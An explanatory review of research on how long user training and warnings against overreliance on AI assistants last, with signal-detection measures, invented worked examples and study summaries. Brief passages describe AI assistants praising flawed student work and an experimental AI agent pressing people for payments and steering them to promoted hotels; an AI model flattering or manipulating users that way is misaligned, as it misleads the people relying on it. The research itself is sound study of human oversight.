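# How long user training against overreliance on AI assistants lasts

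## What overreliance is and what it means for training to last

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's advice when that advice is wrong. Researchers studied the problem in other kinds of automation long before chatbots existed. Today it mostly concerns AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which answer questions in ordinary language, draft text and write code, and which state errors as fluently as facts. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions lawyers who filed a court brief with six case citations that a language model had invented, and programmers who accept suggested code with security holes in it.

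Employers, schools and developers try to prevent such mistakes. Training is instruction or practice before people use an assistant, meant to change how they treat its advice. A warning is a message during use that the AI may be wrong. A reminder is a short message, repeated at intervals, that restates a point the user already knows. A booster is a later session that repeats or refreshes earlier training.

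There is some evidence that measures of this kind change what people do the same day, but how long the change lasts is much less certain, since people forget lessons and stop noticing messages they have seen many times. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately and concluded that researchers have barely explored how reliance develops over time. Much of what is known about duration therefore comes from related research on misinformation, errors of judgement, phishing emails and security warnings.

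### Accepting and rejecting advice

Overreliance has an opposite. Underreliance means rejecting an AI's advice when it is right, as when a doctor dismisses a correct AI diagnosis and the patient dies of a treatable disease, an example adapted from *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024). Each failure has its own rate:

overreliance rate = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice

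underreliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

A user who accepts everything the AI suggests has an overreliance rate of 100% and an underreliance rate of zero, and a user who rejects everything has the reverse. Since either rate can be zero while the other is 100%, readers can't infer the other from a study that reports only one.

Researchers differ in which cases they count as overreliance. Some include every case of wrong advice, even when the person already held the same wrong belief before seeing it. Others first ask for the person's own answer and count only the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed, because advice that confirms a mistake hasn't changed the person's mind. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that used each method. The two methods can give very different rates for the same people, so their figures are not directly comparable.

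An overreliance rate of zero is also not always the right target. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, borrows a thought experiment about a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. When the person is unsure, accepting the AI's answer is sensible, even on the rare occasion when it turns out to be wrong. Calibrated reliance means relying on an AI to the degree that its accuracy on the task warrants. That standard applies to the user's policy for accepting answers, whereas the two rates above score single outcomes. The rates also require someone to mark every answer as right or wrong, which works better for quiz questions than for a ten-page memo with one invented figure.

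### Trust and reliance

Reliance is a behaviour, while trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure with questionnaires. People's answers only loosely predict how much they rely on a system. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies of automation and found that the correlation between trust and reliance across people was on average quite low. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation (r = 0.425) between people's scores on a trust questionnaire and how often they followed an AI's recommendations. The scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

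Even when people distrust a tool, they may use it because it saves time or is available. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics in AI answers, but still relied heavily on AI.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, observed the gap under controlled conditions. In their first experiment, 123 students each discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant and learned the correct answer after every conversation. For 37 of the students, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. These students noticed, and afterwards rated their likelihood of following the assistant's advice in real life at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among students whose assistant had been right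 each time. Yet in the fifth conversation, 61% of them switched to the assistant's answer, compared with about 40% expected by chance.

The design weakens this result, because the researchers chose a question the student felt unsure about for the last conversation, and the assistant's answer was right for about half of the participants. The 61% therefore measures reliance in general, not overreliance specifically. Still, most of these students followed the assistant despite their poor opinion of it, so a course that lowers trust scores may have changed little else.

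### Discernment and blanket caution

If users accept fewer wrong answers after training, they may have gained discernment, which is the ability to tell right advice from wrong, or they may just be showing blanket caution, which means accepting less advice of every kind. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction formally, between the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation and the person's difficulty in telling one situation from another.

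Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, can be used to measure each. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using it to analyse how people oversee AI, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied it to how people take advice. In this theory, each answer seems more or less sound to the user. Right answers seem sounder on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. The user accepts any answer that seems sound enough to pass their own threshold.

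Let *H* be the share of right advice that the user accepts, and *F* the share of wrong advice that the user accepts. *F* is then the overreliance rate, and 1 − *H* the underreliance rate. The two measures are:

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)] ÷ 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The first measure, *d′*, represents discernment. It is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong answers leave, and it is zero when a person accepts right and wrong advice equally often. The second measure, *c*, is the position of the threshold, which is negative when the person accepts advice readily and positive when they tend to reject it. Training that only makes people more cautious about all advice raises *c* and doesn't change *d′*.

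In an invented example, an office worker asks an assistant 100 yes-or-no questions, and it answers 80 correctly and 20 incorrectly. Because each question has only two possible answers, a worker who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one. Without training, the worker accepts 72 of the 80 right answers and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. Two colleagues, Ana and Ben, would have done the same if they had not taken a course on AI errors. Ana now rejects more answers, both right and wrong, while Ben rejects mainly the wrong ones.

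| | Untrained worker | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 72 | 52 | 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Overreliance rate | 70% | 35% | 35% |
| Underreliance rate | 10% | 35% | 12.5% |
| *d′* (discernment) | 0.76 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| *c* (threshold) | −0.90 | 0.00 | −0.38 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 78 | 65 | 83 |

The course halved overreliance in both Ana and Ben, but that rate alone doesn't show that Ana's decisions got worse and Ben's got better. Ana avoided seven wrong answers but lost 20 right ones, so her correct decisions fell from 78 to 65. She would have made 80 correct decisions by accepting everything the assistant told her. Ben avoided the same seven errors and lost only two right answers, and he is the only one of the three who does better than the assistant working alone.

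Ana's trade still leaves her better off than her untrained colleague if accepting a wrong answer does more than about three times (20 ÷ 7) as much harm as rejecting a right one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for setting the threshold, which is to multiply the ratio of true to false statements by the ratio of what is at stake in each. With 80 right answers, 20 wrong ones and equal stakes, the result is four. A worker should then reject an answer only if the impression it leaves is at least four times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one. Ana rejects as soon as the two are equally likely. However the two kinds of mistake are weighted, she never does better than Ben, because he accepts the same number of wrong answers and keeps 18 more right ones.

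Real users can also start out too reluctant to take an AI's advice. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on topics from skin cancer to fake videos, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When people's first judgement differed from the AI's, they adopted its advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Putting these pooled rates into the formulas gives a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63, which means weak discernment and a strong lean towards rejection. More caution would have made these people's decisions worse. However, the AI in these datasets gave a verdict or a probability without arguing for it. The students who talked with an assistant in the experiment by Jones and colleagues were far easier to persuade.

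In practice, one measure can also change without a detectable change in the other. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Here a "hit" meant spotting a theme that was present, so *c* described how much evidence people needed before they said yes. People who saw AI recommendations needed less evidence than people who worked without AI. Neither *d′* nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference.

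Training can produce the same kind of shift. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) describes a single brief lesson that helped people tell real pictures from deepfakes (realistic images made by AI) without making them more suspicious of the real ones. It contrasts this with an earlier course by other researchers, which repeated its lesson and led people to call more images fake, both real and synthetic, probably because the practice material contained no real images. Lessons on AI assistants that show only the assistant's mistakes may carry the same risk, and so may tests. Peh and colleagues point out that a test that gives credit only for catching errors rewards suspicion, and they recommend including true but surprising statements alongside the false ones.

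Many experiments show each person only a few wrong answers, and someone who accepts none of them has an *F* of zero, for which z is infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number of wrong answers accepted and 1 to the number shown, so 0 out of 20 becomes 0.5 ÷ 21, or 2.4%.

The other concerns misinformation research, where discernment often means something simpler. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) defines it as the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false headlines they believe, or *H* − *F*. This score can rise when only the threshold has moved. In the invented example, it is 20 points for the untrained worker, 30 for Ana and 52.5 for Ben. Ana appears to have improved, although her *d′* has hardly changed and her decisions are worse. Interpreting such scores safely requires separate figures for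 true and false items.

### What counts as a lasting effect

Training has a lasting effect if trained users behave differently from untrained users at a delayed test, which is a measurement taken days, weeks or months later without new instruction. The effect on overreliance is the untrained group's overreliance rate minus the trained group's, measured at the same time. Retention is the part of the original effect that remains at the delayed test. Decay is a reduction in the effect, whatever the cause.

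The untrained group has to take the delayed test too, because untrained people also change. Suppose that on the day of a course the overreliance rate is 70% among untrained staff and 35% among trained staff, an effect of 35 points. Three months later, the rate has risen to 45% among trained staff and fallen to 50% among untrained staff, who have run into enough errors in their daily work to rely on the AI less. The effect is now five points, so retention is one seventh. A company that followed only its trained staff would credit the course with the full 25-point fall from 70% to 45%, even though the untrained staff improved by 20 points without it.

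The comparison should also cover right advice. If trained users still accept fewer wrong answers after three months, but also accept fewer right answers in the same proportion as Ana, then the course's lasting effect is blanket caution.

Other kinds of evidence are easier to collect, but none can replace this comparison. One is whether people remember the lesson. Peh and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of AI skills, remark that knowing that language models make things up is not the same as catching a fabrication in one's own work under time pressure. Someone may also forget the course entirely but keep the habit of checking sources. Reports of greater caution are no better, for the reasons that apply to trust in general. For example, the students who rated their assistant 2.5 out of seven would have looked well protected against overreliance on a follow-up survey.

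A behavioural test on the same day comes closer, because it measures what people accept. But the lesson is still fresh, and participants can often guess what the researchers hope to see. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, gave 228 Chinese undergraduates access to ChatGPT for a set of reasoning tasks. Half of them also had to answer three short questions before each final answer, such as what would make them reject the recommendation. This half accepted 39.7% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 62.4% for the other half. The difference is large, but the students saw the questions at every task, and the whole session took about 43 minutes. Ren did not test what the students did a week later without the questions, and does not extend the findings to long-term learning.

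Early advantages sometimes vanish. Peh and colleagues cite experiments in which students who took open-book exams scored higher at first but no better than other students on a delayed test. Only a delayed test can show whether the effect of training against overreliance also fades, and it needs a reasonably large number of participants. Some will not return, and those who do may be more conscientious. If the remaining groups are small, finding no significant difference between them does not show that the effect has gone.

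## Training before use: what it changes and how long it has been tracked

Training people before they use an AI system can change how they treat its advice that same day, and in one study the difference was still there two days later. Searches of preprint and medical databases found no study that tested people a week or more after training, but the searches were not exhaustive.

It is also unclear what the training teaches. In some experiments, people followed wrong advice less often afterwards. In one, they mainly rejected correct answers more often, and several experiments did not measure how people responded to correct advice. The results seem to depend on whether people only hear about errors, practise dealing with them, or see the system fail.

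### Telling people about errors

In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka investigated why people in highly automated cockpits make mistakes they would not make when flying by hand. They distinguished omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alert, from commission errors, in which a person overrelies on the machine by following a wrong instruction from it.

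*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes several experiments in which students flew a simple flight simulation. An automated aid told them which button to press and when. In the first experiment, the 40 students who had the aid knew that it sometimes failed and that their gauges were always accurate. They even underestimated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were right when the true figure was 94%. Yet they still followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions.

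A second experiment compared three ways of preparing 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could check the aid against their gauges and map, and others that they must. The rest were also told that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, what two kinds of error this causes, and how to avoid each. Crews given this fuller explanation followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.31 (55%) for crews told they must check and 3.84 (64%) for crews told only that they could. The explanation had no effect on omission errors. A parallel study with professional pilots, which Skitka mentions briefly, found that both kinds of error also persisted in two-person crews.

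Explaining the mistake reduced overreliance by about a third, while ordering people to avoid it had no significant effect. Skitka does not report how many correct instructions each group ignored, so some of the improvement may have come from people being more cautious about all instructions. The test began after five minutes of practice.

In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people shortlisted job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Participants who first read that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly than those who read only general information. A text about their responsibility for the decision had no such effect. People who checked more also tended to pick more suitable applicants, but this was a correlation, and careful people may do both.

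A written lesson about ChatGPT, however, did not reduce students' overreliance on its wrong answers. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave eight maths puzzles to 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. Students first decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer, and if they declined, they chose from four other answers. Beforehand, 19 of them spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it sensibly, with screenshots of real mistakes. The other 17 read only a general introduction. The whole session took about 24 minutes, so the test followed the lesson almost immediately.

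The trained students accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers and the controls 55.9%, which is not a statistically significant difference. But the trained students also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, nearly twice the controls' 19.1%, and that difference was significant. Putting these group averages into the formulas for *d′* and *c* gives a rough picture of what changed:

| | Control students | Trained students |
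|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| *d′* (discernment) | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| *c* (threshold) | −0.51 | −0.15 |

The rise in *c* means that the trained students were more cautious. If the lesson had changed only their caution, *d′* would have stayed at 0.73, and students who rejected this many right answers would have accepted only about 35% of the wrong ones. They accepted 49%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the lesson was worse than blanket caution, because the students rejected more right answers but few additional wrong ones.

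The study is too small to establish that, though. The published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect on overreliance that runs from a 27-point reduction to a 13-point increase. A fall to 35% is within this range, so blanket caution could also have produced the results. Puppart and Aru doubt that the students developed a general aversion to ChatGPT, since aversion should have reduced overreliance too, but with 36 students they could easily have missed such a reduction. The title of their paper is also stronger than the data justify, because the lesson may have reduced overreliance by a useful amount that the experiment could not reliably detect.

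Other details of the study suggest caution. Students who took longer over their decisions accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. The lesson didn't slow students down, as both groups spent about a minute and a half on each decision. Trained students didn't report learning more about ChatGPT's limitations than the controls did, perhaps because they already knew it makes mistakes.

Rejecting ChatGPT's answers also did the students little good. Anyone who rejected a right answer got the puzzle wrong, because the four remaining options did not include it. When students rejected a wrong answer, they chose the right one in only 22 of 69 cases, not much better than the one in four expected from guessing. On a puzzle about two clocks, one fast and one slow, 18 students rejected ChatGPT's wrong answer, but only one of them found the correct answer.

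An explanation helped in Skitka's simulation and not in Estonia, perhaps because Skitka's students could check an instruction by glancing at a gauge they knew to be accurate, while the Estonian students could check an answer only by working it out themselves. A few minutes of reading can tell people that an answer may be wrong, but it can't give them a way to check. The two experiments differ in many other ways, though, and Puppart and Aru cite another, by Morrill and Noetel, in which a five-minute text about AI reduced both overreliance and underreliance. The evidence on short texts is mixed, and none of it extends beyond the first session.

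### Practising with an assistant

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) combined explanation with practice and tested the pupils two days later. The pupils, aged 13 to 15 at a French school, attended a two-hour workshop on how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can still be wrong. They then worked in small groups with prompts, the instructions that users type into an assistant. For each task, they predicted whether a given prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary.

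Two days later the pupils had 90 minutes to use a chatbot to solve six science problems on material the workshop had not covered. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The pupils did not know that three of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, which made a vague or incomplete answer likely. A control group that had not attended the workshop did the same problems. The final analysis covered 76 workshop pupils and 40 controls.

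The clearest difference was in how often pupils questioned an answer. After accepting an incomplete prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the control group. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. Pupils in both groups were more likely to call an answer correct when it came from a complete prompt, but the difference was larger among workshop pupils. Their final marks were slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

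These results suggest that workshop pupils became somewhat better at telling incomplete prompts from complete ones. They accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the controls, while the two groups accepted complete prompts at similar rates (74.4% and 79.2%). Control pupils scored about 4.3 points lower when they replaced a complete prompt with their own wording than when they kept it. Workshop pupils showed no such drop, so they seem to have learned how to improve a prompt as well as when to distrust one.

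However, the statistical support is uneven. The workshop's effect on incomplete prompts did not differ significantly from its effect on complete ones. Clerc and colleagues also calculated *d′*, which measures how well pupils told the two kinds of prompt apart. The workshop group scored higher (0.53 against 0.28), but the difference could be due to chance. These acceptance rates also don't measure overreliance, because a pupil who accepts an incomplete prompt may still spot the poor answer.

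The way the groups were formed is a bigger problem. Clerc and colleagues let the school timetable determine which classes attended the workshop, rather than assigning pupils at random. The groups had similar attitudes to AI beforehand, but one may have been better at science. The analysis accounted for each pupil answering several questions, but not for classmates sharing teachers and lessons. More than a fifth of the pupils who attended the workshop (27) were absent on the day of the test, while control pupils had only one session to attend. If the absent pupils were less motivated than the rest, the workshop looks more effective than it was.

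The control pupils had no alternative activity, so the workshop pupils may have behaved differently partly because they received extra attention or guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The study is good evidence that pupils who attend a workshop can behave differently two days later, but weaker evidence that the workshop caused all of the difference.

In another kind of practice, people play the part of a language model in training. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, built a tutorial in which people predict the next word, imitate sample answers and pick the reply that earns the higher reward. The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to this tutorial or to a video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked with an AI agent that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without giving a cause, or recommended hotels with some marked as "featured".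 The tutorial group had 42% lower odds of paying or of choosing a hotel that the agent promoted.

Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, so a questionnaire on trust would have missed the difference in behaviour. Fewer people in the tutorial group donated to Save the Children, which looks like general resistance to persuasion rather than rejection of wrong advice, since such a donation isn't a mistake. However, tutorial participants who did pay gave more to the charity ($72 on average, against $63) and less to the agent that named no cause ($43 against $61). Fan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people responded to the ethics of the request, but the averages leave out everyone who refused, and the tutorial may have changed who refused. The conversations took place in the same session as the tutorial.

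### Meeting failures during training

Training can also let the system fail while people are using it. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared this with a spoken warning alone, using a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Twenty-four engineering students, one of whom the researchers later excluded, spent four hours learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day they practised with an automated aid that raised an alarm and diagnosed each fault, and then worked with it for 100 minutes. All the students heard that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten practice faults, while for the rest it worked perfectly until the test.

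When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only heard about failures also missed it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures during practice. At the aid's second miss, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had learned from one miss roughly what the second had learned from training. The advantage of training disappeared within the session because the other students caught up, not because the trained students forgot. Whether users of AI assistants catch up in the same way depends on the errors they notice in ordinary use.

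The last fault in the test came with a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students acted on it, with almost no difference between the groups. Experience of missed alarms therefore did not measurably protect students from following wrong advice. Most of the students who acted on the false diagnosis had checked too little, but one in five had looked up all the readings that contradicted it and followed it anyway.

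Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment from the same laboratory with the opposite arrangement. The aid gave false diagnoses during practice, and the students later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than a group who had only heard that failures might occur. But they did not watch the system more closely than that group while the alarm was off. In both experiments, people learned which function of the aid was unreliable but did not become suspicious of its other functions.

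Encouragingly, these students did not turn against the aid as a whole. But the result also suggests that training by exposure protects people mainly against the failures they have seen. If the same applies to AI assistants, office workers who have practised on invented citations will check citations but may still accept a faulty calculation. This is an extrapolation from a small experiment with a very different machine, in which each student faced only one false diagnosis.

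Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, proposes building whole AI courses around such encounters. The approach is based on inoculation, in which teachers warn people about misleading messages and show them weakened examples in advance. Komissarov expects learners to go through three phases. At first, they are impressed by AI and accept what it produces. Then it fails them in a way that matters to them, for instance by inventing a source or praising flawed work, and they feel frustrated or embarrassed. Finally, they learn to decide in each case whether to accept an answer, verify it or ask a human expert.

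The proposal depends on the second phase. Komissarov argues that instruction alone can't replace it, because students who have only heard about AI fabrications are less resistant to them than students who have been fooled by one. The course therefore moves from creative tasks, where a failure does little harm, to factual and personal ones. Learners sort tasks by risk with a traffic-light scheme, in which a birthday poem is green and a contract clause is red.

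The evidence so far comes from teaching. In autumn 2025, 57 students took an online programming course with an AI voice as co-instructor. One student let the AI design an entire program, which produced wrong results during a live demonstration. The student called the experience "humiliating" and afterwards designed program structures independently, using AI only for individual functions. Another student watched a classmate immediately find an error in a statistical analysis that the AI had praised, and from then on asked the AI what was wrong with an approach before asking for its approval. Komissarov's study of the course had no control group and no measurements from before and after it, and Komissarov acknowledges the risk of noticing mainly the cases that fit the theory.

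The automation experiments support only part of this. As Komissarov would predict, students who had only heard about missed alarms did badly at the first one. But the fuller explanation in Skitka's experiment reduced overreliance without any staged failure, so explanation alone can sometimes work. Komissarov also hopes that training will build resistance to errors the course never covered, which inoculation researchers call umbrella protection. Bahner and colleagues found no such carryover from one function of their aid to another.

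Komissarov lists the tests that are still missing. Researchers would have to randomly assign learners to inoculation-style teaching, conventional instruction or no teaching, and use a validated test to measure whether they trust AI to the right degree. They would also have to record what learners actually do with AI after a delay, and check whether practice with one kind of AI error helps with other kinds. Komissarov suggests trying a game in which players write flattering and misleading AI replies.

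Any such trial should also count how often people reject correct answers. Puppart and Aru cite research by Dietvorst and colleagues which found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it afterwards, even when it was right. A course designed to embarrass its students could easily have this effect.

### Errors that remain after a long course

Most of this training lasted between a few minutes and a few hours, and a longer course might have a larger effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About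 70% did, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

Doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors given flawed ones. The adjusted gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. Only three of the six cases contained planted errors, so the gap in those cases was probably larger than the average gap. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap in reasoning scores on the flawed cases was about 23 points.

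These numbers do not measure the course's effect. In the plan registered before the trial, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), every doctor completes the training and only the quality of the advice varies at random. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points to these errors, or they might have lost 30, which would mean the course helped considerably. To find out, researchers would have to give flawed and error-free advice to both trained and untrained doctors and compare how far each group's scores fell.

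The trial does show that doctors remained vulnerable after 20 hours of training, even though using the AI was optional. This agrees with a review of research on older automation, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That conclusion is compatible with Skitka's results if "prevented" means eliminated, because even the best-prepared crews in the flight simulation followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

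The trial doesn't show how long the effects of training last either. According to the university's public record, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, doctors needed at least ten hours of instruction with hands-on practice to take part, but the entry requirements didn't limit how long ago they had received it.

### How long researchers have followed trained users

The longest known interval between training on AI reliance and a test of behaviour is two days, in the French school study. In the other experiments that compared groups given different preparation, participants took the test in the same session.

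| Study | Preparation | Time before the test | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Explanation of automation errors | Same session | Wrong instructions followed, events missed |
| Bahner and colleagues | Failures during practice | Same session | Faults missed, false diagnosis followed |
| Kupfer and colleagues | Text about system errors | Same session | Checking of recommendations, choice of applicants |
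| Puppart and Aru | Text read for about four minutes | Same session | Wrong answers accepted, right answers rejected |
| Fan and colleagues | Role-play as a language model | Same session | Payments made, promoted hotels chosen |
| Clerc and colleagues | Two-hour workshop | Two days | Prompts accepted, answers judged, follow-up questions |

Even two days overstates the follow-up, because Clerc and colleagues did not measure how often pupils adopted a wrong answer from the chatbot. None of these experiments tested whether trained people still accepted less wrong advice than untrained people after the day of the training, so it is unknown whether that effect lasts even one night.

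The workshop result makes it unlikely that pupils lose everything they learned by the time they get home. It provides little evidence on whether the effect lasts at least until the end of a term or the next annual course, as a school or an employer would want. Clerc and colleagues present their findings as short-term effects and call for studies of retention and repeated practice.

The gap exists partly because delayed tests need many participants. In the Estonian study, students' overreliance rates had a standard deviation of 29 points. With that much variation, researchers need about 60 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point reduction in overreliance. If half of the effect fades before the delayed test, they need about 235 in each group for the same chance of detecting the remaining 7.5 points. If a quarter of the participants don't return, researchers need to start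 with more than 300 per group. Fan and colleagues had 274 people in both groups combined.

Showing each person more than four wrong answers would bring these numbers down, because luck would affect each person's rate less. A follow-up test does not always require newly written problems. The French pupils each solved six problems from a pool of twelve, so the six they had not seen could have been used in a second test a month later, as long as the control classes had not yet taken the workshop.

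## Warnings about AI errors: their effect when first shown

A warning appears while people are using an AI system, so they don't have to remember a lesson from days or weeks before. Repetition may weaken a warning's effect later, but only if it had an effect when first shown. Experiments in which people saw a warning for the first time give mixed results. Some warnings reduced overreliance, mainly on a task where people could easily check the AI's answer. Others lowered people's opinion of the AI without detectably changing their beliefs or intentions.

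### Disclaimers attached to an answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of making people more careful with a chatbot's advice. They had 400 Americans, recruited online, each answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, and estimate how many beans were in two jars. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was right about half the time.

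A control group saw only the advice. Another group saw the same advice followed by a disclaimer telling them to verify the information because the AI might not know their full situation. For the remaining groups, the researchers either highlighted the words with the highest model uncertainty or had the model argue for an answer without naming it. The acceptance rates below cover only logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. *d′* (discernment) and *c* (threshold) are calculated from these rates.

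| | Advice only | Disclaimer | Uncertain words highlighted | Answer not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| *d′* (discernment) | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| *c* (threshold) | −0.28 | −0.20 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Highlighting and unnamed answers both reduced overreliance significantly. People in these groups also accepted correct advice less often, by 14 and 8 points respectively, although drops of that size could be due to chance. People who saw the disclaimer accepted wrong advice less often and correct advice slightly more often, as would be expected if they had become better at telling the two apart.

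However, the evidence for that gain is weak. Neither change was significant by itself. Only the ratio of the two acceptance rates was (p = 0.04), and Bo and colleagues tested this ratio 12 times across their tasks and interventions without correcting for the number of tests. If none of the interventions worked, 12 independent tests would still produce at least one significant result almost half the time. These tests overlapped, so the true risk is lower, but a single significant result out of 12 needs replication.

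The bean-jar task did not provide one. Here, helpful advice meant a number closer to the truth than the person's own estimate. Among people who saw the disclaimer, 53% moved more than halfway towards harmful advice, compared with 61% of the control group. For helpful advice, the figures were 74% and 80%. Neither difference was significant. *d′* was almost the same with the disclaimer (0.57) as without it (0.56), while *c* was higher (−0.36 against −0.56). If the disclaimer had any effect on this task, it made people more cautious about helpful and harmful advice alike.

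Leaving out the final number had a much larger effect. People then had to finish a small calculation to learn what the AI recommended, and many apparently skipped it. The share who moved at all towards harmful advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards helpful advice also fell, from 91% to 67%.

None of the interventions significantly improved people's final answers on either task. The disclaimer had one other encouraging result on the logic questions, where people who saw it and followed the AI gained less confidence when the advice was wrong than when it was right. This did not happen in any other group. But everyone in the experiment had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which makes people think for themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot first may react differently to the same disclaimer.

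### Errors people carry over from an AI

Wrong advice can also affect people after they stop receiving it. The psychologists Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute of the University of Deusto in Spain showed this in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023). Participants diagnosed an invented disease from images of tissue samples by deciding whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI labelled each sample as positive or negative. It labelled 50 of the 60 samples correctly but mislabelled the other ten, all of which had 40% dark cells and 60% light cells. The "biases" in the title are systematic errors of this kind, not prejudice.

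An experiment with 199 people used an easy task. Those who worked alone misjudged only 6% of the critical samples, while those with the AI misjudged 35%. The researchers then switched the AI off and showed everyone 25 more samples. People who had used the AI still misjudged 18% of the critical ones, while those who had always worked alone misjudged 5%.

In another experiment, 197 people worked both with and without the AI, in different orders. Those who began with it got 37% of the critical samples wrong while using it and 33% wrong after it was turned off. Those who began alone got 7% wrong, but this rose to 37% once the AI started making recommendations, so practicing alone first didn't protect them. About four in five participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice.

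Vicente and Matute suggest that the AI's influence may continue because people need time to start examining the samples properly again, or because they have learned the AI's faulty rule. The paper describes the influence as long-term, but participants took the test without the AI immediately afterwards, so the experiments don't show whether the influence lasts until the next day.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether a message could keep people from following an AI's wrong recommendations. Participants read the message once, on a screen just before they began, so it falls between a warning and a very short lesson. In the first experiment, with 175 students, those told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong followed 13% of the wrong ones, compared with 20% for those told that 80% were correct and 29% for those told nothing about its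 accuracy.

In Vicente and Matute's experiment, students who knew the AI's error rate followed wrong advice less often than uninformed students, but the difference was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. The uninformed students followed wrong advice even though they overestimated how often the AI was wrong. Their average estimate was 22%, and the true figure was 17%. Vicente and Matute also conclude that it is better to state the error rate than the accuracy rate, but the difference between the groups given those two figures could easily be due to chance.

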